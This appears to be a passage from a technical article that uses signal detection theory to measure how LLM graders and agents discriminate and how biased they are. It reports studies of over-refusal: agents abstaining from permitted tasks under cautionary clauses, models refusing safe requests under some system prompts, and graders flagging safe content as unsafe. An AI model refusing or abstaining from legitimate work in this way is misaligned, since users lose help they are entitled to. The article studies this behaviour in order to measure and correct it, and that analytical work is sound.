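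| Replies | Instruction | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Ordinary | .80 | .20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Cooking | Strict | .63 | .09 | 1.68 | 0.50 |
| Overdose | Ordinary | .95 | .48 | 1.68 | −0.80 |
| Overdose | Strict, and the threshold moves | .87 | .29 | 1.68 | −0.30 |
| Overdose | Strict, but the threshold stays put | .95 | .48 | 1.68 | −0.80 |

In the last row, the grader follows the instruction on cooking but not on overdose, so a general request for caution won't correct its bias toward answering yes on the sensitive topic.

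If d′ changes too, either the theory's assumptions are wrong, for example because the evidence varies more for one class of replies than for the other, or the instruction had an effect the tester didn't intend. It may have changed what the grader looks for, or the grader may follow it for only some replies, which makes the threshold vary and lowers d′.

Changing the definition of the property is a different kind of test, because it changes which items are signal items. The tester has to recalculate both rates with the new labels. A good grader should change its verdicts on the items whose labels changed and on no others.

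### Thirteen models and 72 system prompts

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (November 2026), Gupta and Tanwisuth tested how instructions affect refusals. They wrote 72 system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The prompts came in eight families, each prioritising a different behaviour, such as answering directly, refusing, or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of clarity. A vague refusal prompt told the model to be "safety-first", an explicit one described the requests to refuse, and the most detailed kind added what to do in unclear cases.

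Each of the 13 models received the same requests under every prompt. A refusal counted as a yes, so refusing an unsafe request was a hit and refusing a safe one was a false alarm. The study measured each factor's influence with partial η², the share of the variation it accounts for after setting aside the other factors' contributions.

| Factor | Partial η² for d′ | Partial η² for c |
|---|---|---|
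| Model | .914 | .942 |
| Prompt family | .080 | .286 |
| Clarity | .014 | .188 |

Prompt family affected both d′ and c, but it accounted for much more of the variation in c. Every model refused more readily under the refusal prompts (average c of .302) than under the prompts to answer directly (.553). As prompts became clearer, c fell from .506 to .435 to .363, but d′ did not change significantly (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). A model with these average values would refuse 75% of unsafe requests and 5% of safe ones under the vague prompts, and 80% and 6% under the most detailed ones.

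The difference between families is larger for willingness to refuse than for discrimination, both by η² and on a common scale. The largest reported gaps, 0.25 for c and 0.21 for d′, look more alike than the η² values suggest because the two measures are scaled differently. A change of 0.25 in c moves z(H) and z(FA) by 0.25 each in the same direction, whereas a change of 0.21 in d′ requires each to move by only about 0.1, in opposite directions.

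The thresholds moved too little for the steady d′ to confirm the equal-variance assumption. Even if the slope of the ROC curve were 0.7, the shift caused by clarity would lower d′ by only about 0.05.

The detailed prompts failed to raise d′, which is more informative. They included rules for telling safe requests from unsafe ones, such as an instruction not to refuse someone who only wants harmful text summarised or classified. These rules could have improved discrimination, but they mainly made models refuse more.

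The evidence for the newest models is limited. Ten open-weight models answered 850 requests, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 because of cost. Only 8 of the 28 requests that all the models answered were unsafe. The main result doesn't depend on these three models. With the ten open-weight models alone, partial η² for prompt family was .063 for d′ and .360 for c.

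The models were deciding whether to refuse a request, not whether a text had a property, and this is a more important limit on what the results show about graders. A model that recognised a dangerous request but offered a safe alternative, or asked what the user meant, was scored as not refusing, so its d′ could be low even if it recognised danger well. Another limit is that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled the responses without seeing the requests. A person labelled 105 of the responses and agreed with the model on 72.

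### Agents told to hold back

*AgentAbstain* ran a similar test with agents. Across 17 models under ordinary instructions, d′ ranged from 0.99 to 2.06 and c from 0.01 to 0.85, where a yes means abstaining and a positive c means a lean toward acting. It then reran all 526 tasks on three of the models with one of two clauses added to the instructions. The mild clause gave the agent permission to ask a question or decline if something was unclear. The strong clause, written with knowledge of the kinds of problem in the benchmark, listed checks to make before acting, such as whether the request was consistent and whether the agent had the right tools.

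| Model | Added clause | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | .188 | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mild | .291 | 1.79 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strong | .407 | 1.77 | −0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | .076 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mild | .145 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Strong | .095 | 1.80 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | .054 | 1.49 | 0.85 |
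| Gemini 3 Flash | Mild | .099 | 1.72 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Strong | .115 | 1.90 | 0.24 |

Claude Opus 4.7 behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. Its criterion fell by 0.66 in two steps while d′ hardly changed. By the end, it abstained from 41% of the tasks it should have done.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's response bias (c) and discrimination (d′) changed separately. The mild clause halved c without affecting d′. Replacing it with the strong clause left c unchanged and raised d′ from 1.35 to 1.80. The hit rate rose from about 62% to 69% while the false alarm rate fell, which a threshold shift alone could not cause. The gain in d′ is about 2.4 standard errors, assuming the d′ estimates from these two runs are as uncertain as the estimate from the run without a clause.

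Gemini 3 Flash's d′ also rose, but its hits and false alarms both increased. A shift along a single ROC curve could explain this if the slope were about 2, which would be unusually steep. It seems more likely that the strong clause helped both models find problems, since agents told to check for contradictions can look up more information before they act.

A grader can't collect more evidence from a fixed reply, but a checklist could change which parts the grader attends to. A tester who wants to learn about the threshold should therefore use an instruction like "say yes only if you are sure", without adding "check the doses against the drug's label".

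### A threshold or a preference for a word?

A model may seem reluctant to say yes because it wants strong evidence, or because it tends to answer "no" to any question. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate these explanations. They asked 44 open models whether using a given tool would be wise in a given situation. For example, a humidifier would help in a very dry room and do harm in a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule scored each case from −3 to +3 by how much closer to normal the tool would bring things, and the right answer was yes whenever the score was above zero.

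For each model, they fitted a curve to the share of yes answers at each score u:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(u − τ)))

The slope a measures how sharply yes answers increase with the score, and corresponds to d′. The crossing point τ, which corresponds to c, is the score at which the fitted chance of a yes is one-half. A positive τ means the model answers yes less often than it should under the rule. Because the same rule scores every question, a τ of zero means the same thing for every model, whereas c depends on the mix of items in a test.

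The slope rose with model size within most families, and it correlated with d′ on three of four other tests of whether models can distinguish when to act from when not to. Of the 21 models that answered without reasoning first and had a well-determined τ, 18 had a positive τ.

The crossing point, τ, comes from a smooth curve that doesn't describe the models well, because they responded to whether the score was negative but hardly at all to its size. For 9 of the 21 models, the share of yes answers never reached one-half, and τ is only where the fitted curve would reach it. Dong and colleagues found that τ follows c/d′ almost perfectly. By their formula, a model with a c of 0.5 has a τ of about 1.5 if its d′ is 1 and 0.7 if its d′ is 2. A tester who used τ to compare cooking and overdose could therefore mistake a loss of discrimination for a shift in the criterion.

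Reversing the question separates a preference for a word from a high threshold for acting. Dong and colleagues asked 16 of the models whether using the tool would be a mistake, or a similar question, so that "no" meant going ahead. A high threshold for acting raises τ under both wordings, while a preference for "no" raises it under the original wording and lowers it under the reversed one. The average of the two τ values is therefore the threshold, and half their difference is the preference.

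GLM-4-32B appeared very cautious under the original wording, with a τ of 2.56, only because it had a preference of 3.42 for "no". Its threshold was −0.86. For phi-4, a τ of 1.45 combined a threshold of 2.19 with a slight preference for "yes". Of the 16 models, 4 had thresholds close to zero and a strong preference for "no". The other 12 remained cautious after correcting for these preferences.

The same check changed the interpretation of a training experiment. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate copies of themselves whose internal activity had been pushed toward "yes". The training lowered τ in all four (just short of significance in one) and didn't significantly change the slope. But most of the shift changed sign under the reversed wordings, so on these questions the training had mainly taught the models to prefer "yes". The two models they examined more closely also acted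 more readily on tests without a yes/no answer, which a preference for "yes" could not fully explain.

A tester can ask a grader "Does this reply contain an error?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is this reply free of errors?". The tester then recodes the answers to the second question so that reporting an error counts as a yes. Suppose grader A's c on overdose is −0.80 for the first question. If c is also −0.80 for the second, the grader leans toward reporting errors. If it is +0.80, the grader leans toward the word "yes". A preference for one word affects the difference in c between the two topics only if the preference differs between them.

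### When the definition of "unsafe" changes

Alloula and colleagues had 13 graders, three of them specialised safety models, classify requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. The standard definition covered five categories, such as self-harm and sexual content, and in most of them it counted neutral information as safe. The main tests used 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean.

Removing the definition from the prompt changed average accuracy by no more than about 2 percentage points. The graders may have learned most of the standard definition in training, since it resembles the policies of the large AI companies, so this small change doesn't show that they ignore definitions. But good accuracy under a standard policy can't show whether a grader has applied the policy in its prompt.

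Alloula and colleagues therefore tried two definitions that differ from common policies. Under the mixed definition, all mentions of self-harm were safe and all sexual content was unsafe. Under the strict definition, any mention of the five categories was unsafe, even a question about where to find resources on self-harm. The new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the graders changed only about 5% on average. Accuracy fell by up to 15 points.

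The graders weren't simply ignoring everything in their prompts. In another test, the requests contained slang or referred to events from after July 2024, and adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.06. Irrelevant explanations made little difference. So the graders could use new facts about a text more easily than they could use a new rule for judging it. (F1 depends on both discrimination and bias, so the increase can't be assigned to either.)

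Graders that changed few verdicts under one new definition also tended to change few under the other (correlations of .55 to .65). GPT-5.2 was among the most adaptable and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. Adaptability didn't correlate significantly with accuracy under the standard definition, so a tester can't infer a grader's adaptability from its agreement with human labels.

### What a flip rate leaves out

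The share of verdicts that change, or flip rate, doesn't show whether the right ones changed. Suppose a new definition changes the labels of 150 out of 1,000 items, and two graders each change 50 verdicts. (The numbers are invented.)

| Grader | Verdicts changed on the 150 relabelled items | Verdicts changed on the other 850 | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective grader | 50 (33%) | 0 (0%) | 5% |
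| Erratic grader | 8 (5%) | 42 (5%) | 5% |

The selective grader changes its verdicts too rarely under the new definition, but only where the definition calls for a change. The erratic grader's changes are unrelated to the definition. An unstable grader would also have a high flip rate under both definitions, which could explain some of the correlation between the two rates.

The 15% target is probably also too high, because it assumes that the graders' original verdicts were all correct. A grader that had already called a neutral question about self-harm unsafe would be right under the strict definition without changing its verdict. The graders' average balanced accuracy, the mean of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, was 67% under the standard definition. If they were right about the same share of the relabelled items, only about 10% of all verdicts would need to change. The observed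 5% would still fall clearly short, but it would be about half of the needed change instead of a third.

A grader can also appear to follow a new definition when only its threshold has changed. The strict definition changes labels only from safe to unsafe, so a grader that applied a lower threshold for "unsafe" to every item would make many of the right changes. The mixed definition is a better test because it requires changes in both directions. A lower threshold would help the grader label sexual content unsafe, but it would not help it label self-harm safe.

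To calculate d′ and c, the tester needs to sort the items into four groups:

- safe under both definitions;
- safe under the old one and unsafe under the new one;
- unsafe under the old one and safe under the new one;
- unsafe under both.

The tester can calculate the hit rate and false-alarm rate for both definitions from the number of items in each group and the number of yes verdicts each group gets under each definition. If a grader applies the new definition, its d′ should be about as high with the new labels as it was with the old ones. If it keeps using the old definition, its d′ will fall when the tester scores it with the new labels, even though it understands the texts as well as before. Repeating this for each category would show whether the grader adopts the new definition less fully on some topics than on others.

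### Replacing "unsafe" and "safe" with "1" and "2"

Alloula and colleagues also hid the purpose of the task by removing the words "safe" and "unsafe" from the prompt and asking the graders to answer "1" or "2" for the same categories. Under the new definitions, this more than doubled the flip rate. They conclude that the graders had understood the definitions, but that the concept of safety interfered with applying them.

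The changes were not always improvements, as the balanced accuracies for the multilingual dataset show:

| Definition | Text to be graded | Answers "unsafe" or "safe" | Answers "1" or "2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Request | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Mixed | Request | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Strict | Request | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Standard | Request and reply | 72.6% | 70.8% |
| Mixed | Request and reply | 68.9% | 69.3% |
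| Strict | Request and reply | 68.4% | 49.4% |

The large gain for requests under the mixed definition supports their conclusion. But under the strict definition, the neutral labels reduced accuracy to chance on replies. Across all three datasets, the neutral labels raised accuracy in 8 of the 10 comparisons that used a new definition.

Balanced accuracy doesn't separate d′ from c either. If a single unbiased grader improved from 57.5% to 68.1%, its d′ would have risen from 0.38 to 0.94. But a grader whose d′ stayed at 0.94 would show the same improvement if its criterion moved from 1.4 or −1.4 to zero. The neutral labels could have helped the grader tell the items apart, or only removed a strong bias toward one answer.

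The prompt that used the labels "1" and "2" also rewrote the definition as a list that stated, for each category, which content belonged in which class. These clearer rules might have made the graders more adaptable even with the original labels. Alloula and colleagues found that rewording the original prompt made little difference to most graders, but they tested this with the standard definition, which the graders barely needed. A better control would combine the rewritten rules with the labels "unsafe" and "safe". Swapping the meanings of "1" and "2" for half of the test would also reveal any preference for one of the numbers.

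### False alarms under the ball-sport rule

The rule that only ball sports are unsafe gives the clearest evidence that dangerous content can affect a grader's verdicts. The prompt defines all content unrelated to sports as safe, so a grader that calls such a text unsafe because it is dangerous can't be using a reasonable but stricter definition of harm.

The graders could apply the rule to neutral texts. Alloula and colleagues first tested them on 240 chatbot replies, 100 about ball sports, 40 about other sports and 100 about subjects such as photosynthesis. Most graders were more than 95% accurate, and the researchers single out only Llama Guard and Nemotron, two of the specialised safety models, as doing much worse. A grader with 95% accuracy would have a false-alarm rate under 9% even if all its mistakes were false alarms. None of the multilingual requests mentions sports, so every mistake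 on them is a false alarm, and the Claude models and Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of them wrong.

This comparison comes close to showing a topic effect directly, but the neutral texts were also in English and written by models, while the multilingual requests were written by people in four other languages. Comparing false-alarm rates within the multilingual dataset, between the 310 requests that are unsafe under the standard definition and the 469 that are safe, would avoid this problem. The paper describes the test items as unsafe in one place and as the whole dataset in another. If they were the whole dataset, an error rate of 15% could mean that a grader flagged 38% of the unsafe requests and none of the safe ones, while a rate of 45% would have to include at least 40 false alarms on safe requests.

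The false alarms also don't show how well the graders could still detect ball sports in dangerous texts, because the test had no dangerous texts that mentioned one. A grader might flag 30% of the dangerous texts without a ball sport. If it also flagged 98% of the dangerous texts with one, its d′ would be 2.58 and its main problem would be a bias toward "unsafe". If it flagged only 60% of them, its d′ would be 0.78 and danger would be seriously interfering with its judgment. To distinguish these cases, the test would need dangerous texts that mention a ball sport, such as a threat to attack the crowd at a football match.

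Finally, the grader had to answer "unsafe" or "safe". It might correctly detect that a violent request doesn't mention a ball sport and still not label it safe. Asking "Does this text mention a ball sport?" would remove that conflict. If the false alarms then disappeared, the problem would be applying the label "safe" to dangerous content, and a tester could fix it by changing the labels. If they remained, the dangerous content would be affecting even a simple factual judgment, which is much closer to what a tester fears when a grader checks an overdose reply for errors.

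## Do a model's internal states separate the property when its answers do not?

Changing the answer labels can reveal whether a word such as "unsafe" is skewing the answers, but the tester still sees only answers. A tester with access to the model's weights can also examine its activations, the long list of numbers that each layer computes for every word or part of a word in a text. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those activations. To train one, the tester runs labelled replies through the grader, records the activations h at one layer and position, and finds the probe weights w that best separate replies with errors from replies without them. The probe's score for a new reply is the weighted sum w·h. Training the probe doesn't change the grader.

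These scores work like ratings, so the tester can calculate their AUC on replies that were not used to train the probe, then convert that AUC to d′. The tester can do the same with graded answers, such as the log-odds of a yes, to compare the probe and the answers on one scale. The impaired grader in the running example has an answer d′ of 0 on overdose. If a probe had a d′ of 2 on the same replies, the grader's activations would contain information about errors, even though its answers don't reflect that information. If the probe's d′ were also near 0, the information would probably be missing or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

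### Recognising AI-written text

In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock compared probes with answers in six open base models, which have only learned to predict text, and in their post-trained versions. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant and includes safety training. The models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. The table shows the median d′ of the probes and the range of d′ for the answers. The prompt was the same before and after post-training.

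| Texts | Probes | Answers, base models | Answers, post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The probes separated the texts well in every model, while most of the answers were near or below chance. When Laubrock shuffled the labels, the probes' average AUC fell to .50, so they had not simply memorised the texts.

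Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change across the six model families was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). The average was −0.29 when taken over three wordings of the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with all three. Where developers had released intermediate versions, most of the change appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example conversations. Later training on preferences usually added little.

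The models' activations contained ordinary cues of vocabulary and style, but their answers were either unrelated to these cues or related to them in the wrong direction. Word frequencies alone were enough for a classifier to reach a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages, higher than the median probe's, and to separate the other texts almost perfectly.

### Constant verdicts can hide different problems

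In 23 of 36 combinations of model version and text set, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate were then both close to 0 or both close to 1, so they gave very little information about d′. The graded scores could still order the texts. For example, a model might answer "human" every time while its log-odds of "AI" average −5 for AI texts and −4 for human texts. On average, it would then be slightly closer to answering "AI" when a person wrote the text.

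Several models showed this kind of reversal. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, so a random AI segment got a higher "AI" score than a random human one only about 24% of the time, and changing the threshold can't correct that ranking.

Other constant verdicts are easy to correct by moving the decision threshold. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether conclusions followed from their premises. It answered yes to all 1,200 questions, although the right answer was no for half of them. Its log-odds of answering yes still separated valid from invalid conclusions well, with a d′ of 1.72. A single new threshold, fitted on arguments with other structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, almost exactly what the equal-variance model predicts for that d′. A probe of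 the model's internal states did somewhat better, with a d′ of 2.28. In a version with 4 billion parameters, both had a d′ of 3.74.

The threshold problem didn't come from post-training in this case, because the base version of the small model already answered yes almost every time.

A tester who sees only the verdicts cannot tell these two situations apart, so a better test compares a probe with graded answers. If both have a similar d′, moving the threshold should recover most of the lost accuracy. If the graded answers have a much lower d′, the problem is in how the model uses the information when it answers.

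Examples in the prompt also had different effects in the two studies. Four worked examples moved the threshold of Villuri and colleagues' small model almost exactly to the centre and largely preserved its ranking of the conclusions. In Laubrock's study, 16 labelled examples reliably raised d′ in 12 of 17 conditions, so they changed which texts seemed more AI-like to the models. Some post-trained models still had a negative d′ on the chat messages with the examples.

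### Does a stated base rate move only the criterion?

Laubrock also tested the theory's prediction that telling a model how common AI texts are should change c but not d′. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved c by 1.19 on average and d′ by 0.14, the latter in no consistent direction. These averages cover 72 combinations of model version, text set and answer order. In 24, c did not move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares. In the other 48, c moved by about 1.8 on average, always toward "AI".

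The prediction was only approximately right, because d′ changed by a statistically reliable amount in 28 of the 72 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for a fair test, c changed reliably in all 14 and d′ in three. When a tester rewords a grader's prompt, a change of 0.1 or 0.2 in d′ probably doesn't mean much.

The size of the shift was less consistent. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of an AI text by 16, so an ideal observer who believed the statement would add ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds for every text. The base models added only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six added between 3.67 and 10.93, partly because post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general. The shift also depended on the wording. For the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence named the share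 of human texts first.

Post-trained models also shifted their judgments of some texts much more than others. This can change the ranking of the texts, and therefore d′. A tester who tells a grader the true error rate to correct its bias should therefore check for overcorrection and changes in the ranking.

### A judgment that post-training repaired

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true. Probes in all six base models separated true from false statements perfectly, with a d′ of 4.54, the highest value the test could measure. The answers were much more uneven:

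| Model | Answer d′, base model | Answer d′, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

(The Gemma base models rarely chose either of the two answer words, so their values are less certain.)

Laubrock found a likely reason for the poor answers by training a probe on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applying it to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe ranked false negated statements above true ones. The models' general signal for truth seemed to track whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

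Post-training changed little where the model's answers already reflected most of the information a probe could find in its internal states. On statements about miscellaneous facts, OLMo 2's base model had an answer d′ of 1.79 and a probe d′ of 2.15, and post-training raised the answer d′ only to 1.84.

The training data may explain why post-training helped one judgment and harmed the other. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false. Laubrock searched it for requests to judge whether an AI had written a text and found none.

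### Where does the change happen?

Laubrock used activation patching to locate the change. This method copies activations from one version of a model into another while the second processes the same prompt. If copying the activations at certain positions transfers the first version's judgments, those positions carry the difference between the two versions.

Apertus's answers on the textbook summaries had a d′ of 0.43 in the base model and −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning. Copying the base model's activations for the text, taken halfway through the network, into the fine-tuned model left d′ near zero. Copying its activations for the question after the text, at the same depth, raised d′ to 0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. By this depth, therefore, the base and fine-tuned models differed in how they used the text to answer the question.

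The difference may still have started earlier, because by then the question's activations have taken in information from the text at every lower layer. In the lower half of Apertus, the activations for the text carried part of the difference. For negated statements in OLMo 2, the statement's activations transferred 82% of the repair at layer 12 of 32, so fine-tuning had changed how this model represented the statement as well as how it answered.

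The change also wasn't confined to the last few layers. Laubrock combined the first 8 layers of Apertus's base model with the remaining 24 of its fine-tuned version, and the hybrid had a d′ of 0.59. The reverse combination had a d′ of −0.50. Both values lie outside the range of the two original models, so the hybrids don't simply behave like one or the other. Still, the early layers clearly mattered.

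If a version from before safety training is available, a tester could use patching on a safety-trained grader that fails on overdose. Replacing the grader's activations for the reply with the earlier version's would test whether safety training changed how the grader represents the reply. Doing the same for the question would test whether the change had reached the question's activations by the patched layer. A positive result from this second test could reflect a change in how the grader represents the reply or in how it uses that representation, because the question's activations already draw on the reply in earlier layers.

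### Two thousand labelled examples

Laubrock then changed the training data directly. Every version of the experiment fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model on the same 20,000 conversations. Some versions added 1,994 judgments about whether an AI had written a German news text, with either correct or random labels. Another added an unrelated question about each text's subject. These are the resulting values of d′ for the answers, averaged over three runs:

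| Test texts | Correct labels | Random labels | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| News like the training texts | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

The correct labels greatly improved the answers on three kinds of text but reversed them on the fourth, chat messages. Features that mark a news article as AI-written tend to mark a chat message as human. Even a word-frequency classifier trained on the news articles tended to score human chat messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones, with a d′ of −0.53.

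The fine-tuned model still had the information about the chat messages. A probe trained on those messages had a d′ of 1.32, compared with 1.42 in the base model. But the fine-tuned model's answers to individual messages now correlated at .68 with a probe for AI-written *news*. With random labels, the correlation was .04.

The ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline that followed OLMo 2's official post-training. The experiment therefore shows that a few labels can set the direction of a judgment, but it does not show that the developers' data caused the decline in this way.

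It also suggests an explanation for topic effects that doesn't involve aversion. A grader could learn cues that indicate errors in replies about neutral topics, then apply them to replies about overdose, where the same cues indicate correct replies. Its d′ on the overdose replies would be low or negative even if safety training had no effect on it.

### Do graders have unused information?

Laubrock's results make it plausible that training can leave information in a grader that its answers don't reflect. They are weak evidence of how often this happens on sensitive topics, because authorship isn't one. The models had 4 to 12 billion parameters, so the effect may be weaker or absent in larger graders. Post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so the study doesn't show that safety training caused the drop of 0.34. A more direct test would compare versions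 from just before and just after safety training, using items in which the property and the topic vary independently.

In the study closest to grading, *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 graders on pairs of answers in which the worse one looks better on the surface. The graders' verdicts, averaged over both orders, were right 45.6% of the time. Probes on the same graders' activations were right 84.6% of the time. For a forced-choice task, these accuracies correspond to d′ values of about −0.2 and 1.4.

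Always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time on this test, so the probes could have learned little more than to detect length. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probes' accuracy fell to 68.6%, or a d′ of about 0.7. That was still well above the 50.7% they got with shuffled labels.

The gap was much smaller on most other tests. On a set of safety preferences, the probes were right 64.7% of the time and the order-averaged verdicts 60.8%. The probes had no advantage on two tasks where the graders scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Graders seem to leave the most information unused when a surface feature points to the wrong answer. A sensitive topic might be such a feature, but the study didn't test this.

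### Harmfulness and the tendency to refuse

If safety training makes a grader averse to a topic, the aversion might come from its representation of harm or from a learned tendency to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that the two are distinct. Activations at the end of a user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model wrongly refused or accepted it. Activations just before the model's reply clustered by whether the model refused.

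Zhao and colleagues also shifted the model's activations on harmless requests and asked it whether each request could cause harm. Shifting them toward "harmful" tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them toward refusal generally left it at "No". They conclude that a model can internally judge a request harmless and still refuse it. But models also use "No" to refuse, so the second result could partly reflect a preference for that word.

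Studies of training support the same conclusion. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the truthfulness direction in activation space was very similar before and after post-training, while the refusal direction was different. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed OLMo 3 through training. Its representation of moral content was nearly complete by the end of pretraining, but its refusal signal had only a weak precursor then and mostly formed during post-training. Refusal in this model seemed to depend on a narrow signal of harm, but a similar test on Llama suggested that Llama's refusals drew on broader moral content.

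Other work suggests that a model's internal evidence can itself be biased. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025), harmless requests that models wrongly refuse have internal representations that overlap with those of malicious requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that models more often refuse harmless requests whose activations resemble those of phrases they learned to refuse. However, that study measured activations at the final position, where the decision to refuse may already be present, so the resemblance could be a result of that decision rather than its cause.

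Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used requests that one model refused and another answered to test whether an internal harm score reflects the request or the model's own behaviour. On their scale, zero means that the score has no special link to the model's own refusals. Across 15 open models, the harm score's value on this scale was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. The value for the model's own probability of starting with a refusal was about 0.45. So the earlier score mostly reflected the request, and the later one partly reflected what the model was about to do.

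The separate harm signal wasn't especially accurate. Mishra and colleagues reworded requests so that harmful ones looked innocent and harmless ones looked alarming. The best probes of the model's activations at the end of the request had an AUC of .81, the same as a classifier that used only a general-purpose summary of the text.

They also compared each internal score with the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate, typically 4.5%. The refusals caught 32% of the harmful requests, the original harm score, measured at the end of the request, caught 23%, and the same kind of score measured just before the reply caught 44%. The last score did better mainly because it tracked whether the model was about to refuse. Some of its advantage came from refusals that the study's list of refusal phrases had missed.

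One harmless request shows how the two kinds of false alarm can differ. It asked for synonyms of "happy" but included the word "murder". Llama 3 8B answered it, although the harm score at the end of the request flagged it, so the word affected the internal evidence but not the behaviour. Gemma 3 12B refused it, and only the score just before the reply flagged it.

None of these studies independently varied a property such as factual error and the sensitivity of the topic. A model grading replies about overdoses might have separate internal signals for error, harm and refusal, and its verdict could mix any of them.

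### Testing an averse grader with probes

In an earlier example, grader A's aversion varied between overdose replies, which lowered its d′ from 1.68 to 1.19. A probe trained to find errors could still reach 1.68 if the activations represented errors separately from aversion. If the probe had a higher d′ than the grader's answers on overdose replies, but not on cooking replies, that would suggest that something irrelevant affects the grader's verdicts on overdose. If the probe's d′ were also 1.19, the error and aversion signals might already be mixed at that layer.

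Comparing d′ can't reveal a uniform shift, because the probe and the answers would both stay at 1.68. To look for one, the tester could train an error probe only on cooking replies, then compare its average scores for correct cooking replies and correct overdose replies. A higher average for the overdose replies would fit inflated evidence, and equal averages would fit a lower threshold. Neither result would be conclusive, because the two topics might differ along the probe's direction in a way that doesn't affect the grader's verdicts.

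A probe also has an unfair advantage over the grader, because it learns from labelled items and the grader usually doesn't. It can pick up accidental patterns in the test, including the topic, so it needs crossed items as much as the grader does. The tester should also try the probe on topics it wasn't trained on, since Laubrock's news probe ranked chat messages backwards. If human labellers flagged correct overdose replies because the subject alarmed them, a probe trained on their labels could learn the same mistake.

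Simple text classifiers trained on the same items are a useful comparison for probes. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as hidden activations did. In their main test, a probe had an AUC of .96, but it still reached .82 when they removed the premises. Much of the probe's performance therefore reflected how plausible the conclusion sounded rather than whether it followed from the premises.

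Even if a probe detects the property itself, the grader may not use that information. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a probe can decode the information, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the grader used the information to reach its verdict. They provide evidence for the first two but not the third. In their experiments, how early an intervention could change a grader's verdict had almost no correlation (.06) with how much a probe improved on that verdict. A tester who only wants to catch more errors may need only the first claim, because a probe's score can be useful even if the grader never used that information.

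## How should the results be analysed, and what can be repaired?

A test that crosses the property with the topic gives a yes rate for each of four cells, whether the verdicts come from a grader's answers or from a probe with a cut-off. One regression converts the four rates into the quantities a tester needs:

P(yes) = Φ(b0 + b1·S + b2·T + b3·S·T)

S is +½ for a reply with an error and −½ for a correct one. T is 1 for a sensitive topic and 0 for a neutral one. On neutral topics the terms with T disappear, so z(H) is b0 + b1/2 and z(FA) is b0 − b1/2. There, d′ is therefore b1 and the criterion c is −b0. From neutral to sensitive topics, c falls by b2, which is the topic shift, and d′ changes by b3.

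| Grader | b0 | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0 | 1.68 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Grader B | 0 | 1.68 | 1.34 | −1.07 |
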